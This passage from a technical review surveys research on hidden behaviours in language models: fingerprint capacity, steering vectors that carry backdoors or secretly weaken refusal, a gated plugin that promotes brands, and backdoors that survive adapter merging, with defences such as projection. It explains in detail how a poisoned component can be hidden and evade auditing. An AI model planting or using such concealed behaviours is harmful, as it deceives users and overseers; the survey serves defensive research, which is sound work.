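The improvement came mainly from choosing responses differently. Nasery and colleagues run the original model on a key and rank every possible next token by probability. They exclude the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and choose at random among the next three. One key ends with "they play a vital role", which most writers would continue with "in". The planted response is "as", which is less common but still makes sense.

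On average, the original model gives such a token a probability of 1.4%, or odds of about 1 to 70. Training has to multiply those odds by 70 to make the token as likely as all the others combined. A token chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 typically starts with a probability below 1 in 128,000, so training has to multiply its odds by at least 128,000. That takes a much larger change to the model's output, and because natural English keys resemble ordinary text, more of that change affects ordinary use.

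Nasery and colleagues compared the two kinds of response with 1,024 pairs. They also tested regularization that pulls the weights back toward their original values after every training step and mixes in text written by the original model.

| Response | Regularization | Average benchmark score | Pairs recalled after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
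| Plausible token | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible token | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Plausible responses did less damage and also lasted longer. Regularization protected the model's abilities further, but made the fingerprints easier to erase.

Random responses do little harm if the keys are strings of random words. This agrees with the algebra, since a nonsense key probably produces activations unlike those of ordinary text. But anyone running the model could filter out such keys, which makes them less useful as secret tests.

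Plausible responses also take fewer bits to store. If the original model narrows the choice to three tokens, the update has to store only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per response, compared with 17 bits for a random token. Adding 20 bits to recognize each key brings the total for all 24,576 pairs to about 530,000 bits, less than 1% of the estimated 80-million-bit ceiling for a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model. Such an adapter would therefore have room for all the pairs, but it is unknown whether training could store them without damaging the model.

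### How many pairs survive further training

Nasery and colleagues tested whether fingerprints survive further training by fine-tuning the fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. The model still reproduced 77% of 1,024 pairs (about 790) and more than 60% of 8,192 (at least 4,900). Larger sets therefore keep more pairs in total, though a smaller share of them.

A larger set is more fragile because regularization limits how far the model can move from the original. With more pairs to fit, the planted responses have a lower average probability after training, so a smaller disturbance can make another response more likely. Most of the pairs the model forgot had a lower probability to begin with. Fine-tuning on math problems erased fewer fingerprints than fine-tuning on Alpaca did, presumably because math problems have less in common with the keys.

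*PREE* shows the opposite pattern, with the larger set of fingerprints lasting better. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the two models recalled 53% and 59% of 250 fingerprints, but 89% and 92% of 500. This is surprising, and *PREE* gives results for too few set sizes to establish a trend.

Fingerprints can also fail without further training. When Nasery and colleagues put other instructions around the key, recall of 1,024 fingerprints fell from 99% to 55%. Adding varied system prompts to the training data brought recall back to 98.5%.

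### Why a one-token response is a weak payload

A fingerprint only has to change one token after one particular input. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) calls planting a single fingerprint "a relatively trivial task" because the model only has to memorize one input-output pair. For a backdoor that triggers French summaries, the model has to recognize the trigger in articles it has never seen and keep writing in French to the end of the summary.

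An unmodified model might also give this response. Nasery and colleagues choose it at random from three tokens, so a model that has never seen the fingerprint could match it up to a third of the time. Ten matches in a row would be good evidence of copying, since the probability of that by chance is at most about 1 in 59,000. But one slightly unusual word is a very minor hidden behavior.

Nasery and colleagues also planted longer responses, with little loss in the model's benchmark scores. But they used their special method to choose only the first token and let the original model write the rest. The model would probably continue that way after the first token anyway, so the longer response adds almost nothing to store. When the responses were unrelated English sentences, the scores fell as the sentences grew longer. How much a planted response lowers the scores therefore depends less on its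 length than on how much of it the model would not have written by itself.

Some sustained behaviors may need almost as little capacity as a fingerprint. A bilingual model that has written one sentence in French will usually write the next in French too, so a backdoor may only have to cause the initial switch. Other behaviors, such as inserting a false figure into every third paragraph, require the backdoor to keep overriding the model's usual predictions. The fingerprint totals don't measure how many behaviors of this second kind could coexist.

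### Fingerprints in adapters

Researchers often use LoRA to plant fingerprints, but generally not to test how many will fit. *CTCC* (2025) trained rank-8 adapters on about 2,000 fingerprinting samples in about an hour on one graphics card. Many samples can teach the same trigger, so the number of samples is not the number of fingerprints. *DNF* (2026) also uses LoRA, and adds examples that resemble the trigger but call for an ordinary answer, so that the trigger doesn't fire by mistake. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) trained fingerprint adapters on base models and transferred them to versions that others had fine-tuned. The fingerprints worked 100% of the time in all four model families.

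In a side experiment, Nasery and colleagues came close to planting a large set of fingerprints in an adapter. They froze the original weights, made each MLP slightly wider, and trained only the new units on 1,024 fingerprints. Adding 0.1% more parameters improved the model's benchmark scores compared with ordinary fingerprint training. That is fewer than 10 million parameters, against about 40 million in a rank-16 adapter for a model of similar size. However, unlike a LoRA's correction to a matrix, which is linear, each new unit can switch on or off depending on the input. The experiment also measured the effect on the model's abilities, not how many fingerprints a given number of new units could hold.

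The best evidence on larger numbers in an actual adapter is still Pletenev and colleagues' test, in which a rank-1 adapter learned nearly all of 3,000 new facts.

No published experiment appears to vary both an adapter's rank and its number of triggers. Lelle varied the rank but used only one trigger. The closest substitute, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, varied the rank and the amount of stored data, but it tested facts. Unlike a triggered behavior, a fact does not have to stay hidden or work inside many different inputs.

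A direct test would train adapters at several ranks with anywhere from one to several thousand triggers, first with a shared payload and then with a different payload for each trigger. The algebra suggests that rank should matter little when the payload is shared and more when the payloads differ. Each trigger would need the same amount of training in every run. Otherwise, an adapter with many triggers could fail because it saw each one too rarely, and the failure would look like a capacity limit.

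## Steering-vector experiments: what one added vector can do

An adapter's rank limits how many directions it can add to a layer's output, but training may use only one of them. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues found this in rank-64 adapters for Gemma 3 12B and replaced the adapters with single vectors. They also trained a vector that carried a backdoor, even though it added the same numbers whether or not the trigger was present.

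### Adapters that use one direction

Wang and colleagues studied how fine-tuned models pick up things that their training data never states outright. For example, a model trained to choose the riskier option in many invented scenarios may describe itself as a risk-taker. In another task, the training examples give distances between real cities and a place called only "City 12345", and the trained model can then name the city. A third task refers to a mathematical function, such as 3x + 2, only by a made-up name.

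They adapted only the MLP matrices. On these three tasks, an adapter on one layer did at least as well as adapters on every layer. They then recorded the vector that the single-layer adapter added at each of 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For almost every pair of positions, the cosine similarity between the two added vectors was close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have used 64 directions, but nearly everything it added was a multiple of just one, even in the unrelated passage.

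An adapter can still vary the amount it adds from token to token, which a constant vector can't do. To test whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues extracted the shared direction, fixed its strength at the adapter's average, and added it to the base model. On the function task, the extracted vectors worked in the early layers, though less consistently than the adapter. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on all three tasks. Each vector has 3,840 numbers, while a rank-64 adapter for one MLP matrix of this model has about 1.2 million. In the city and function tasks, however, the program supplied part of the condition by adding the vector only at the made-up name.

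Training from different random starts gave vectors that produced the same behavior but had low cosine similarity to one another. It would therefore be hard to screen published vectors by comparing them with known bad ones.

### How a constant vector can respond to a trigger

In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained one vector and added it to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts of the same kind, the model chose as intended almost 100% of the time.

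Their proposed explanation involves attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query, computed from the current token, by a key, computed from the earlier one. If h is the current token's state and t is an earlier token's state, adding v to h changes the score (leaving out normalization) to

(W_Q h)·(W_K t) + (W_Q v)·(W_K t)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The vector v never changes, but the second term depends on t. Training can choose v so that this term is large for the trigger and small for other tokens. When the trigger is present, the head attends to it and copies information from it. If that information happens to favor the risky option, the model takes the risk.

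The effect can be large because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. Suppose a head attends to 100 tokens with equal scores, so the trigger gets 1% of its attention. If v adds 6 to the trigger's score and nothing to the others, the trigger's share rises to 80%. v has no effect in a prompt without the trigger.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave the last token the queries it would have had without the vector. When they did this in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. The backdoor therefore depends on the vector changing what the last token attends to, but the test doesn't identify the heads involved or show what they copy. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

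Like the threshold unit described earlier, this mechanism works only if the frozen model already represents the trigger distinctly. It may allow a wider choice of triggers, though, because an attention head computes a key for every token in the prompt.

The backdoored model failed a test of whether it would report having a backdoor. With either the vector or the adapter, it did worse than the original model. That test measured self-description, so neither this failure nor the success on new prompts of the same kind shows whether the trigger works in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The experiment also added the vector at only one position, just before the answer, whereas people usually add steering vectors at many positions.

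Wang and colleagues averaged their results over four triggers, apparently planted one at a time. Each attention head has its own query matrix, so one vector could match different keys in different heads. A single vector might therefore carry several triggers, though how many is unknown.

### Where a vector matches an adapter and where it falls short

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended these tests to insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to get another player to say a secret word. They trained a rank-1 adapter on one layer, then replaced it with a single vector, either extracted from the adapter's outputs or trained directly. The table shows how often the model correctly described its trained behavior.

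| Task | Rank-32 adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Word game, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Word game, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues' scores support a narrower claim than their conclusion that one vector can recover the adapter's full behavioral effect. For insecure code, the score is based on the model's answers about whether its code is secure, and doesn't measure whether the code it writes has flaws. A vector could change those answers without changing what the model does.

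Math problems are a better test of behavior. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer of a model and compared the result with a rank-4 adapter and full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors have 32 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers in total, the same as a rank-16 adapter on a single 4096 by 4096 matrix. These are the scores after training and testing on GSM8K:

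| Model | Before training | One vector per layer | Rank-4 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors matched full fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned Llama and fell 5 to 7 points short on the other models. On the harder MATH problems, they beat full fine-tuning by 7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell 2 to 5 points short on the other models. Some of the very large gains probably come from learning the required answer format, because answers were rewarded only if they were correct and written inside a particular marker.

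Sinii and colleagues argue that the adapter closes the remaining gap because it can vary what it adds depending on the input. That fits most of the GSM8K results, but on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter closed less than half of the gap. The adapter also has more parameters than the vectors, so responding to the input may not be the only reason for its advantage.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) later trained a vector at only one layer at a time. Vectors at most layers improved the model, but no single vector matched a full set when the model sampled its answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and full fine-tuning, mostly by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit.

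This last-layer vector adds about the same amount to the score for "To" at every position, but the effect on the token's probability is uneven. Raising a token's score by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20. If "To" already has a 20% chance, as it might at the start of an answer, the chance rises to 83%. If it has a 0.001% chance, as it might in the middle of an equation, the chance rises only to about 0.02%. A vector that favors a brand name could work the same way, with a visible effect only where the name was already a plausible next word.

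Vectors trained for one model can also work in another. When Sinii and colleagues moved a set of vectors from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version, the vectors gave 74% of the gain that the second model got from vectors trained for it. Across closely related pairs of models, the figure ranged from −34% to 94%, with a negative number meaning that the vectors made the model worse. A hidden behavior might therefore carry over to a related model, but its publisher could not rely on the transfer.

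### Unplanned second effects

Steering vectors built for ordinary purposes often change other behaviors too. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one vector built to make three chat models more willing to answer harmless questions and another built to make them write in JSON. Both had the intended effect; the JSON vector, for instance, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But both also made the models comply with more harmful requests, especially when an automated search kept rewording the request. With a vector added, the search succeeded nearly 99% of the time in some cases.

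It isn't surprising that a vector built to reduce refusals also reduces them on harmful requests. The JSON result is more informative, because its training data had nothing to do with refusal. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the first few words of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses. A vector that makes the model open with a brace also makes it less likely to open with "I cannot". (They adjusted the strength of the JSON vector to each input, so it was slightly more than a constant.)

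In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness, which have no obvious connection with refusal. Some vectors raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by as much as 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by as much as 50. To look for a geometric cause, they used harmful and harmless requests to compute a refusal direction for each of six models. A refusal direction is a steering vector that makes the model refuse more.

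The vector's angle to the refusal direction predicted most of this change. In five of the six models, under a simple jailbreak instruction, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on harmful compliance was between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the side effect, so the overlap seems to be a cause of it.

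### How one vector can have two effects

Suppose f is a direction that makes a model write in French and r is a direction that weakens refusal, both of length 1 and at right angles. The vector

v = 0.87f + 0.5r

also has a length of about 1. The parts of the model that respond to f receive a push of 0.87, and the parts that respond to r receive a push of 0.5. The publisher has given the vector a substantial second effect at a cost of only 13% of the first. A slightly higher recommended strength would make up the difference.

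The second part can be enough to make the model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. It changes little that a user would notice on harmless requests, because the model wasn't going to refuse those anyway.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested vectors of this kind on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they made vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase text and bold text, giving eight model-attribute pairs. They made three poisoned versions for each pair and tested them, alongside a clean vector at the same strength, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

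With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55% of the harmful requests, 19 to 51 points more than with the clean ones. The advertised effect changed by at most 11 points, and the largest changes were improvements, which disguised the poisoning in every case except lowercase text on Gemma. A user would probably have rejected that vector, because even the clean version worked only 14% of the time.

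The measured angles fit the geometric account. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the anti-refusal direction, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10. The poisoned vectors had cosines from 0.22 to 0.59, so their components perpendicular to that direction still had 81% to 98% of the full vector's length. Seven of the eight poisoned vectors were also close to the clean ones in length, so checking length would not have exposed them. The cosine does not predict harmful compliance exactly, however. Among the Llama vectors, the one for bold text pointed slightly more toward the anti-refusal direction than the one for lowercase text, but had a smaller effect on compliance.

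### Removing the second effect

If the defender knows the direction r, the algebra suggests a simple repair. Scale r to length 1 and subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

v − (v·r)r

In the French example, this leaves 0.87f. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues did this to their poisoned vectors, harmful compliance fell by 27 points on average, closing about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and clean vectors. The advertised effect changed by at most 9 points. The other 18% of the gap may remain because refusal involves more than one direction, or because the estimate of r was imperfect.

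They also considered a defender who rejects any vector that points too far toward r. For their strongest case, lowercase text on Llama, they made new poisoned vectors whose cosine with r was at most 0.10. These recovered only 3% of the lost harmful compliance, and recovery stayed at or below 9% with limits up to 0.30. In this one case, then, vectors that could pass the test were much less harmful.

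Checking the example texts worked far less well. A language model acting as a safety auditor flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control test, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts. Most of those 17 were variants of one sentence in which a word swap had accidentally produced something disturbing. The texts are individually harmless, and the second effect appears only in the average of their activations.

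The geometric defenses work because refusal is an obvious behavior to protect and its direction is easy to estimate. Detecting a vector that promoted a product or introduced a political slant would require a different test direction. The defender would have to guess the hidden behavior or have a clean vector for the same attribute to compare with.

### A steering plugin with a gate

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, planted exactly that kind of commercial payload, but in something more than a vector. Their plugin contains two vectors and a small trained gate:

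h + α(g(h)v₁ + (1 − g(h))v₂)

The gate g(h) takes the residual stream as input and outputs 0 or 1. On shopping questions, it selects v₁, which promotes a brand. On other inputs, it selects v₂, which makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, the plugin's advertised behavior. A steering vector has no such built-in condition, so the results provide little evidence about what one vector can carry.

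The experiments covered five models and six brands. With the plugin, the models mentioned the chosen brand in 62 to 100% of their answers to neutral shopping questions, although the paper's summary gives the highest rate as 97.8%. These figures overstate the effect for well-known brands, since the models already mentioned the brands in 4 to 60% of answers without the plugin. Mentions of Nike rose from 60% to 84% on Qwen-2.5-7B, while mentions of Mercedes rose from 9% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. The plugin's advertised purpose was to make models refuse harmful requests, and with it they refused 96 to 100% of them, including Mistral-7B, which had refused only 16% before.

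When Yan and colleagues added a brand-promoting vector to existing refusal-strengthening methods without the gate, the model still mentioned the brand in 73 to 80% of answers, but it refused only 56 to 68% of harmful requests. With the refusal methods alone, it had refused 92 and 94%. The gate avoids this interference because the two vectors are never active together.

Yan and colleagues also propose a defense that monitors the residual stream and suppresses unusual changes. They report that it reduces the attack's success rate by 80%, but they give no breakdown by model or brand and do not show whether the advertised refusals survive. This makes the defense harder to judge than the projection defense, which Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested on both effects. A user who can read the plugin's code could also look for the gate, since a plain steering vector doesn't need one.

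### Adding several vectors at once

Earlier attempts to combine the effects of several openly labeled steering vectors had mixed results, according to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026). One study added the vectors into a single vector and mostly failed, while another succeeded with two vectors by inserting each at a different layer.

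Kang and colleagues followed the second approach on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted a vector for the output language at an early layer and vectors for shorter answers or weaker refusal at a middle layer. The language and weaker-refusal vectors together worked better than written instructions for the same two behaviors. That baseline is easy to beat, because safety-trained models often refuse even when instructed not to. The language and shorter-answer vectors together worked less well than instructions on average. All three vectors together again worked better than instructions, but the results varied more across languages.

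Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the angles between the vectors. The language and refusal vectors are almost at right angles, while the language and short-answer vectors overlap slightly in the later layers. This explanation agrees with the algebra, but three kinds of vector are too few to establish the pattern. The vectors were also added at different layers, which matters for hidden behaviors because someone who publishes a single vector for a single layer cannot do the same.

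Exact requirements are much harder to combine. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could give answers that met two or three strict conditions, such as being in Spanish, in capitals and between 50 and 70 words long. Added steering vectors met two conditions only 1.6% of the time and three 0.6% of the time, and the text was mostly broken. Merged adapters succeeded 81.5% and 58.4% of the time on the same combinations. Earlier work had already found such vectors weak at enforcing exact conditions one at a time, so interference may not be the main reason they failed here.

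The largest test is in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which combined nine languages with 14 behaviors, for 126 pairs, on nine models. Each language and each behavior had a vector at every layer. The score combines success on the language, success on the behavior and relevance to the question, and a low result on any of them lowers it sharply.

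| Method | Average score for a pair |
|---|---|
| Two constant vectors | 49.6 |
| Two vectors with separately trained gates | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Two vectors with jointly trained gates | 82.5 |

Each gate sets its vector's strength to a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries plus a constant, so a gated vector is equivalent to a rank-1 adapter plus a steering vector. All the rows with vectors use the same directions, which means much of the problem with constant vectors comes from their strengths. Training the gates together raised the score by nearly 18 points over training them separately. This suggests the vectors interfere with each other, though the joint training also used examples that showed both behaviors at once.

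Constant vectors also damaged the models' general knowledge more than gated vectors did. On four standard tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. Adding a third lowered the average only to 39.2%. With jointly trained gates, the averages were 63.9% for two attributes and 61.2% for three. A user who ran an ordinary benchmark would notice the loss from two constant vectors at these strengths, even without knowing which attributes they added.

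These results suggest that strength limits the number of effects in one vector long before the number of dimensions does. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that at most d directions can be at right angles in d dimensions, so with more than d behaviors, some must overlap. At a width of 4096, this limit is far above the number of behaviors anyone has combined. But N equally strong effects at right angles add up to a vector √N times as long as one of them. Sixteen effects at full strength would need a vector four times as long, and long vectors degrade the text. If the length stays fixed, each of the sixteen effects gets a quarter of its full strength.

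However, a hidden effect may not need full strength. All eight of Aidakhmetov and colleagues' poisoned vectors weakened refusal, and the lowest cosine between a poisoned vector and the hidden direction was 0.22. If a vector carried seven hidden effects with that cosine, and all the directions were at right angles to each other and to the advertised one, the advertised effect would keep √(1 − 7 × 0.22²), or 81%, of its strength. This is only a geometric estimate, because other behaviors may need more strength than refusal does and their directions may overlap.

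## Merging experiments: whether hidden behaviors survive, fade or combine

People often merge several adapters, and a hidden behavior in one of them then has to work in combination with the others. Depending on the formula, merging can leave the weight update that produces the behavior intact, shrink it, or mix it with parts of another adapter.

### Averaging, adding and mixing two adapters

This example reuses the layer that receives four numbers, the second of which is 1 when an article contains "copper kettle". The last number, s, now measures how medical the article is. The first adapter, B₁A₁, adds the French direction f when the phrase is present. The second, B₂A₂, adds a direction m for medical vocabulary, in proportion to s. Each adapter has rank 1.

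Averaging the two updates gives ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂, so the phrase adds only half of f. With k adapters, it adds f/k. Adding the updates without scaling keeps f at full strength.

Both results can have rank 2, because we can place the columns of B₁ and B₂ side by side in one matrix and stack the rows of A₁ and A₂ in another. Combining ten adapters of rank 16 this way can give rank 160. Averaging therefore weakens a hidden effect without removing its direction.

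A third method adds the factors first and then multiplies them:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

Neither adapter contained the last two terms, which are called cross terms. B₁A₂ adds French in proportion to how medical the article is, and B₂A₁ adds medical vocabulary whenever the phrase appears. (Averaging the factors gives the same four terms at a quarter of the strength.)

| Article | Average of updates | Sum of updates | Product of summed factors |
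|---|---|---|---|
| Not medical, no phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical (s = 1), no phrase | ½m | m | f + m |
| Not medical, with phrase | ½f | f | f + m |
| Medical (s = 1), with phrase | ½f + ½m | f + m | 2f + 2m |

With summed factors, a medical article gets the full push toward French even without the phrase. Reversing the sign of every number in B₁ and A₁ leaves B₁A₁ unchanged but reverses both cross terms, which would push medical articles away from French. Two adapter files that behave identically on their own can therefore behave differently when each is merged this way with the same other adapter.

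### How much shrinking a backdoor can withstand

A backdoor that exceeds the required score by a wide margin can lose much of its strength before it fails, so halving an update does not halve its success rate. Suppose a summary can plausibly start only with a French opening or an English one, and the English one normally scores 4 points higher. At full strength, the trigger adds 10 points to the French opening, which then leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%. At half strength, the trigger adds 5 points, so the French opening leads by 1 and has a probability of 73%. The probability falls to 34% at a third of full strength and 5% at a tenth.

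The loss can be greater when a backdoor depends on updates to several layers. If one update helps detect the phrase and a later one uses that signal to make the model respond in French, the part of the effect that needs both is proportional to the product of their strengths. Halving both updates leaves a quarter of that part, and cutting both to a tenth leaves a hundredth.

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual choices of merging coefficient, the number that multiplies each model's weight difference. Simple averaging of N models uses 1/N, while task arithmetic, another common method, often uses 0.3 regardless of the number of models. With six models, a backdoor keeps about 17% of its original weight change under simple averaging and 30% under task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3.

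### Experiments in which merging diluted a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues tested backdoors in image classifiers made by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Existing backdoor methods worked well in a single classifier but succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging. They attribute this to the merging coefficients, because the backdoors disappeared when the coefficients were small.

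Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested stronger dilution in *Backdoor Vectors* by merging one backdoored classifier with nine clean ones for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The trigger was a fixed pattern covering 1% of the image. After merging, the trigger produced the chosen wrong label only 0.2% of the time on one set of images and 0.3% on another, so the backdoor had effectively stopped working.

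Merging can also dilute a hidden behavior in language models. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned a 7-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers from 1 to 5. They trained it to give the top score to any answer containing a certain rare word, which it did for 75 of 80 test answers. They then averaged its weights equally with those of a model that compares two answers and picks the better one. The merged grader gave none of the 80 answers the top score. On clean answers, its grades matched GPT-4o-mini's 43 times, up from 36 before merging.

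The second model was also poisoned, but it had learned to pick a winner rather than write a score, so its backdoor probably did little to reinforce the first model's. Pawlak and colleagues describe earlier work by Arora and colleagues in which merging several backdoored models sometimes cancelled all their backdoors. In Tong and colleagues' test, the backdoor was lost completely even though a coefficient of one half is not especially small, which suggests that shrinking was not the only cause. The backdoor may have depended on several layers, or the second model's update may have counteracted it.

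### Backdoors that survive in image models

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors faded, so they trained one to work over a range of merging coefficients. It succeeded more than 90% of the time after merging, although only one of the merged models had contained it. The trigger could also cause errors on another contributor's task, such as making the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs.

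Pawlak and colleagues studied why such backdoors last. They defined a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus the weights of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. The subtraction separates the change caused by the backdoor from the change caused by the task. They also combined several versions of the same backdoor into one stronger vector. The table shows how often each trigger worked after merging with nine clean models, again with a coefficient of 0.1.

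| Trigger and backdoor vector | CIFAR-100 images | ImageNet-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, single | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fixed pattern, combined | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Pattern that exploits the base model, single | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Pattern that exploits the base model, combined | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed within about 0.2 points of a fully clean merge's, so ordinary tests would not have revealed any of these backdoors. The 27.3% and 12.2% success rates are imprecise, with standard deviations of 12 and 11 points across runs.

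The patterns in the last two rows exploit a weakness that the base model already has. They still worked when all the merged models were clean, whereas the fixed pattern had no effect. Merging cannot dilute this weakness because every model in the merge shares it, and the backdoored model only has to strengthen it. Some of the behavior was never in the update, so a high survival rate for this kind of trigger is weak evidence about how much an update can store.

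### Low-rank adapters and the strength of the update

In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated Zhang and colleagues' attack with adapters. They merged one backdoored image classifier with five clean ones. The backdoor worked 98.6% of the time when it had been planted by full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the rate was 46.8% at rank 4, 57.3% at rank 8 and 58.6% at rank 16. For triggers aimed at another contributor's task, the rate fell from 98.3% with full fine-tuning to between 30% and 42% with LoRA.

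Yin and colleagues suggest that the adapters' updates were too small. Full fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 129 from the base model, while the adapters moved them 4 to 8. But the backdoor kept about half of its success with an update 16 to 31 times smaller, so much of the movement in full fine-tuning probably had little to do with the backdoor.

When Yin and colleagues amplified the part of the adapted weights that carried the backdoor, its success rate rose above 98%. This suggests that the update's strength, more than its capacity, had limited the backdoor. Amplification also leaves a larger weight difference, which a weight scanner might detect, although they describe the result as hard to detect.

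### One backdoor adapter with many task adapters

Two related papers provide the evidence closest to how people use shared language-model adapters. In the first, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a math adapter and, separately, in a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B. The backdoor made the adapted model mention Amazon when it answered questions about OpenAI. They then merged each backdoored adapter with a clean adapter for the other skill.

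Merging lowered the share of answers that mentioned Amazon from 92.5% to 80% when the backdoor was in the math adapter, and from 85% to 55% when it was in the coding adapter. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 questions, so the smaller drop may represent only five answers.

The formula in *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* adds the factors without scaling them, so the backdoor's update stays at full strength. The losses must come from the cross terms or from the other adapter's update.

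Moving an adapter to a different version of its base model has a similar effect. Llama-2-chat is Llama-2 plus the weight difference from its chat training, so loading an adapter trained on Llama-2 onto the chat model combines the adapter with that difference. On the chat model, the math adapter's backdoor worked 60% of the time and the coding adapter's worked 15% of the time. Again, the adapters had not been scaled down, but they were now applied to activations they had not been trained on.

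The second paper, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), tests whether someone can train a backdoor adapter once and then merge it with many existing task adapters, with no further training. The payloads were complying with harmful requests, giving hostile replies, and refusing to answer, and several triggers could activate each one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the payloads and five choices of which matrices the task adapter changes. Each pair shows the task score followed by the backdoor's success rate.

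| Task adapter | Task score before merging | Plain merge | Merge with an adapter designed for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5 | 85.9 / 55.3% | 84.8 / 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 60.2 / 84.8% | 62.7 / 98.0% |
| Writing code | 43.7 | 18.6 / 96.4% | 34.9 / 99.6% |

Training the commonsense task and the backdoor together gave 87.4% on the task and 99.7% on the backdoor. The specially designed adapter came close to these scores without being trained on the task's data. The number of infected adapters in circulation could therefore be much larger than the number of backdoors trained.

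A careful user would find the merged coding adapter less convincing, since it scored almost nine points lower than the original. The results also vary with the base model. On Mistral-7B, with a different arrangement of triggers, the backdoor designed for merging worked 83% of the time alongside the commonsense adapter.

Plain merging was much less predictable. On the commonsense tasks, average backdoor success ranged from 34% to 96.5%, depending on which matrices the adapters changed. Success also depended on the payload in a related comparison, where after plain merging the backdoor for answering harmful requests worked 98% of the time, the one for refusals 41%, and the one for hostile replies 28%. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, so the trigger may not account for the full 98%.

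Both papers also removed parts of the poisoned adapters to see where the backdoor was. In the math adapter, removing the MLP part lowered mentions of Amazon from 92.5% to 35%, and the adapter still did as well on math as a clean one. In one of the *LoRATK* adapters, removing the same part reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero, while removing any of the attention parts had no effect. This agrees with Lelle's patching results. It also suggests that a task and a backdoor may depend on largely separate parts of the adapter, which helps explain why they can coexist after merging.

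### Why some backdoors fade and others survive

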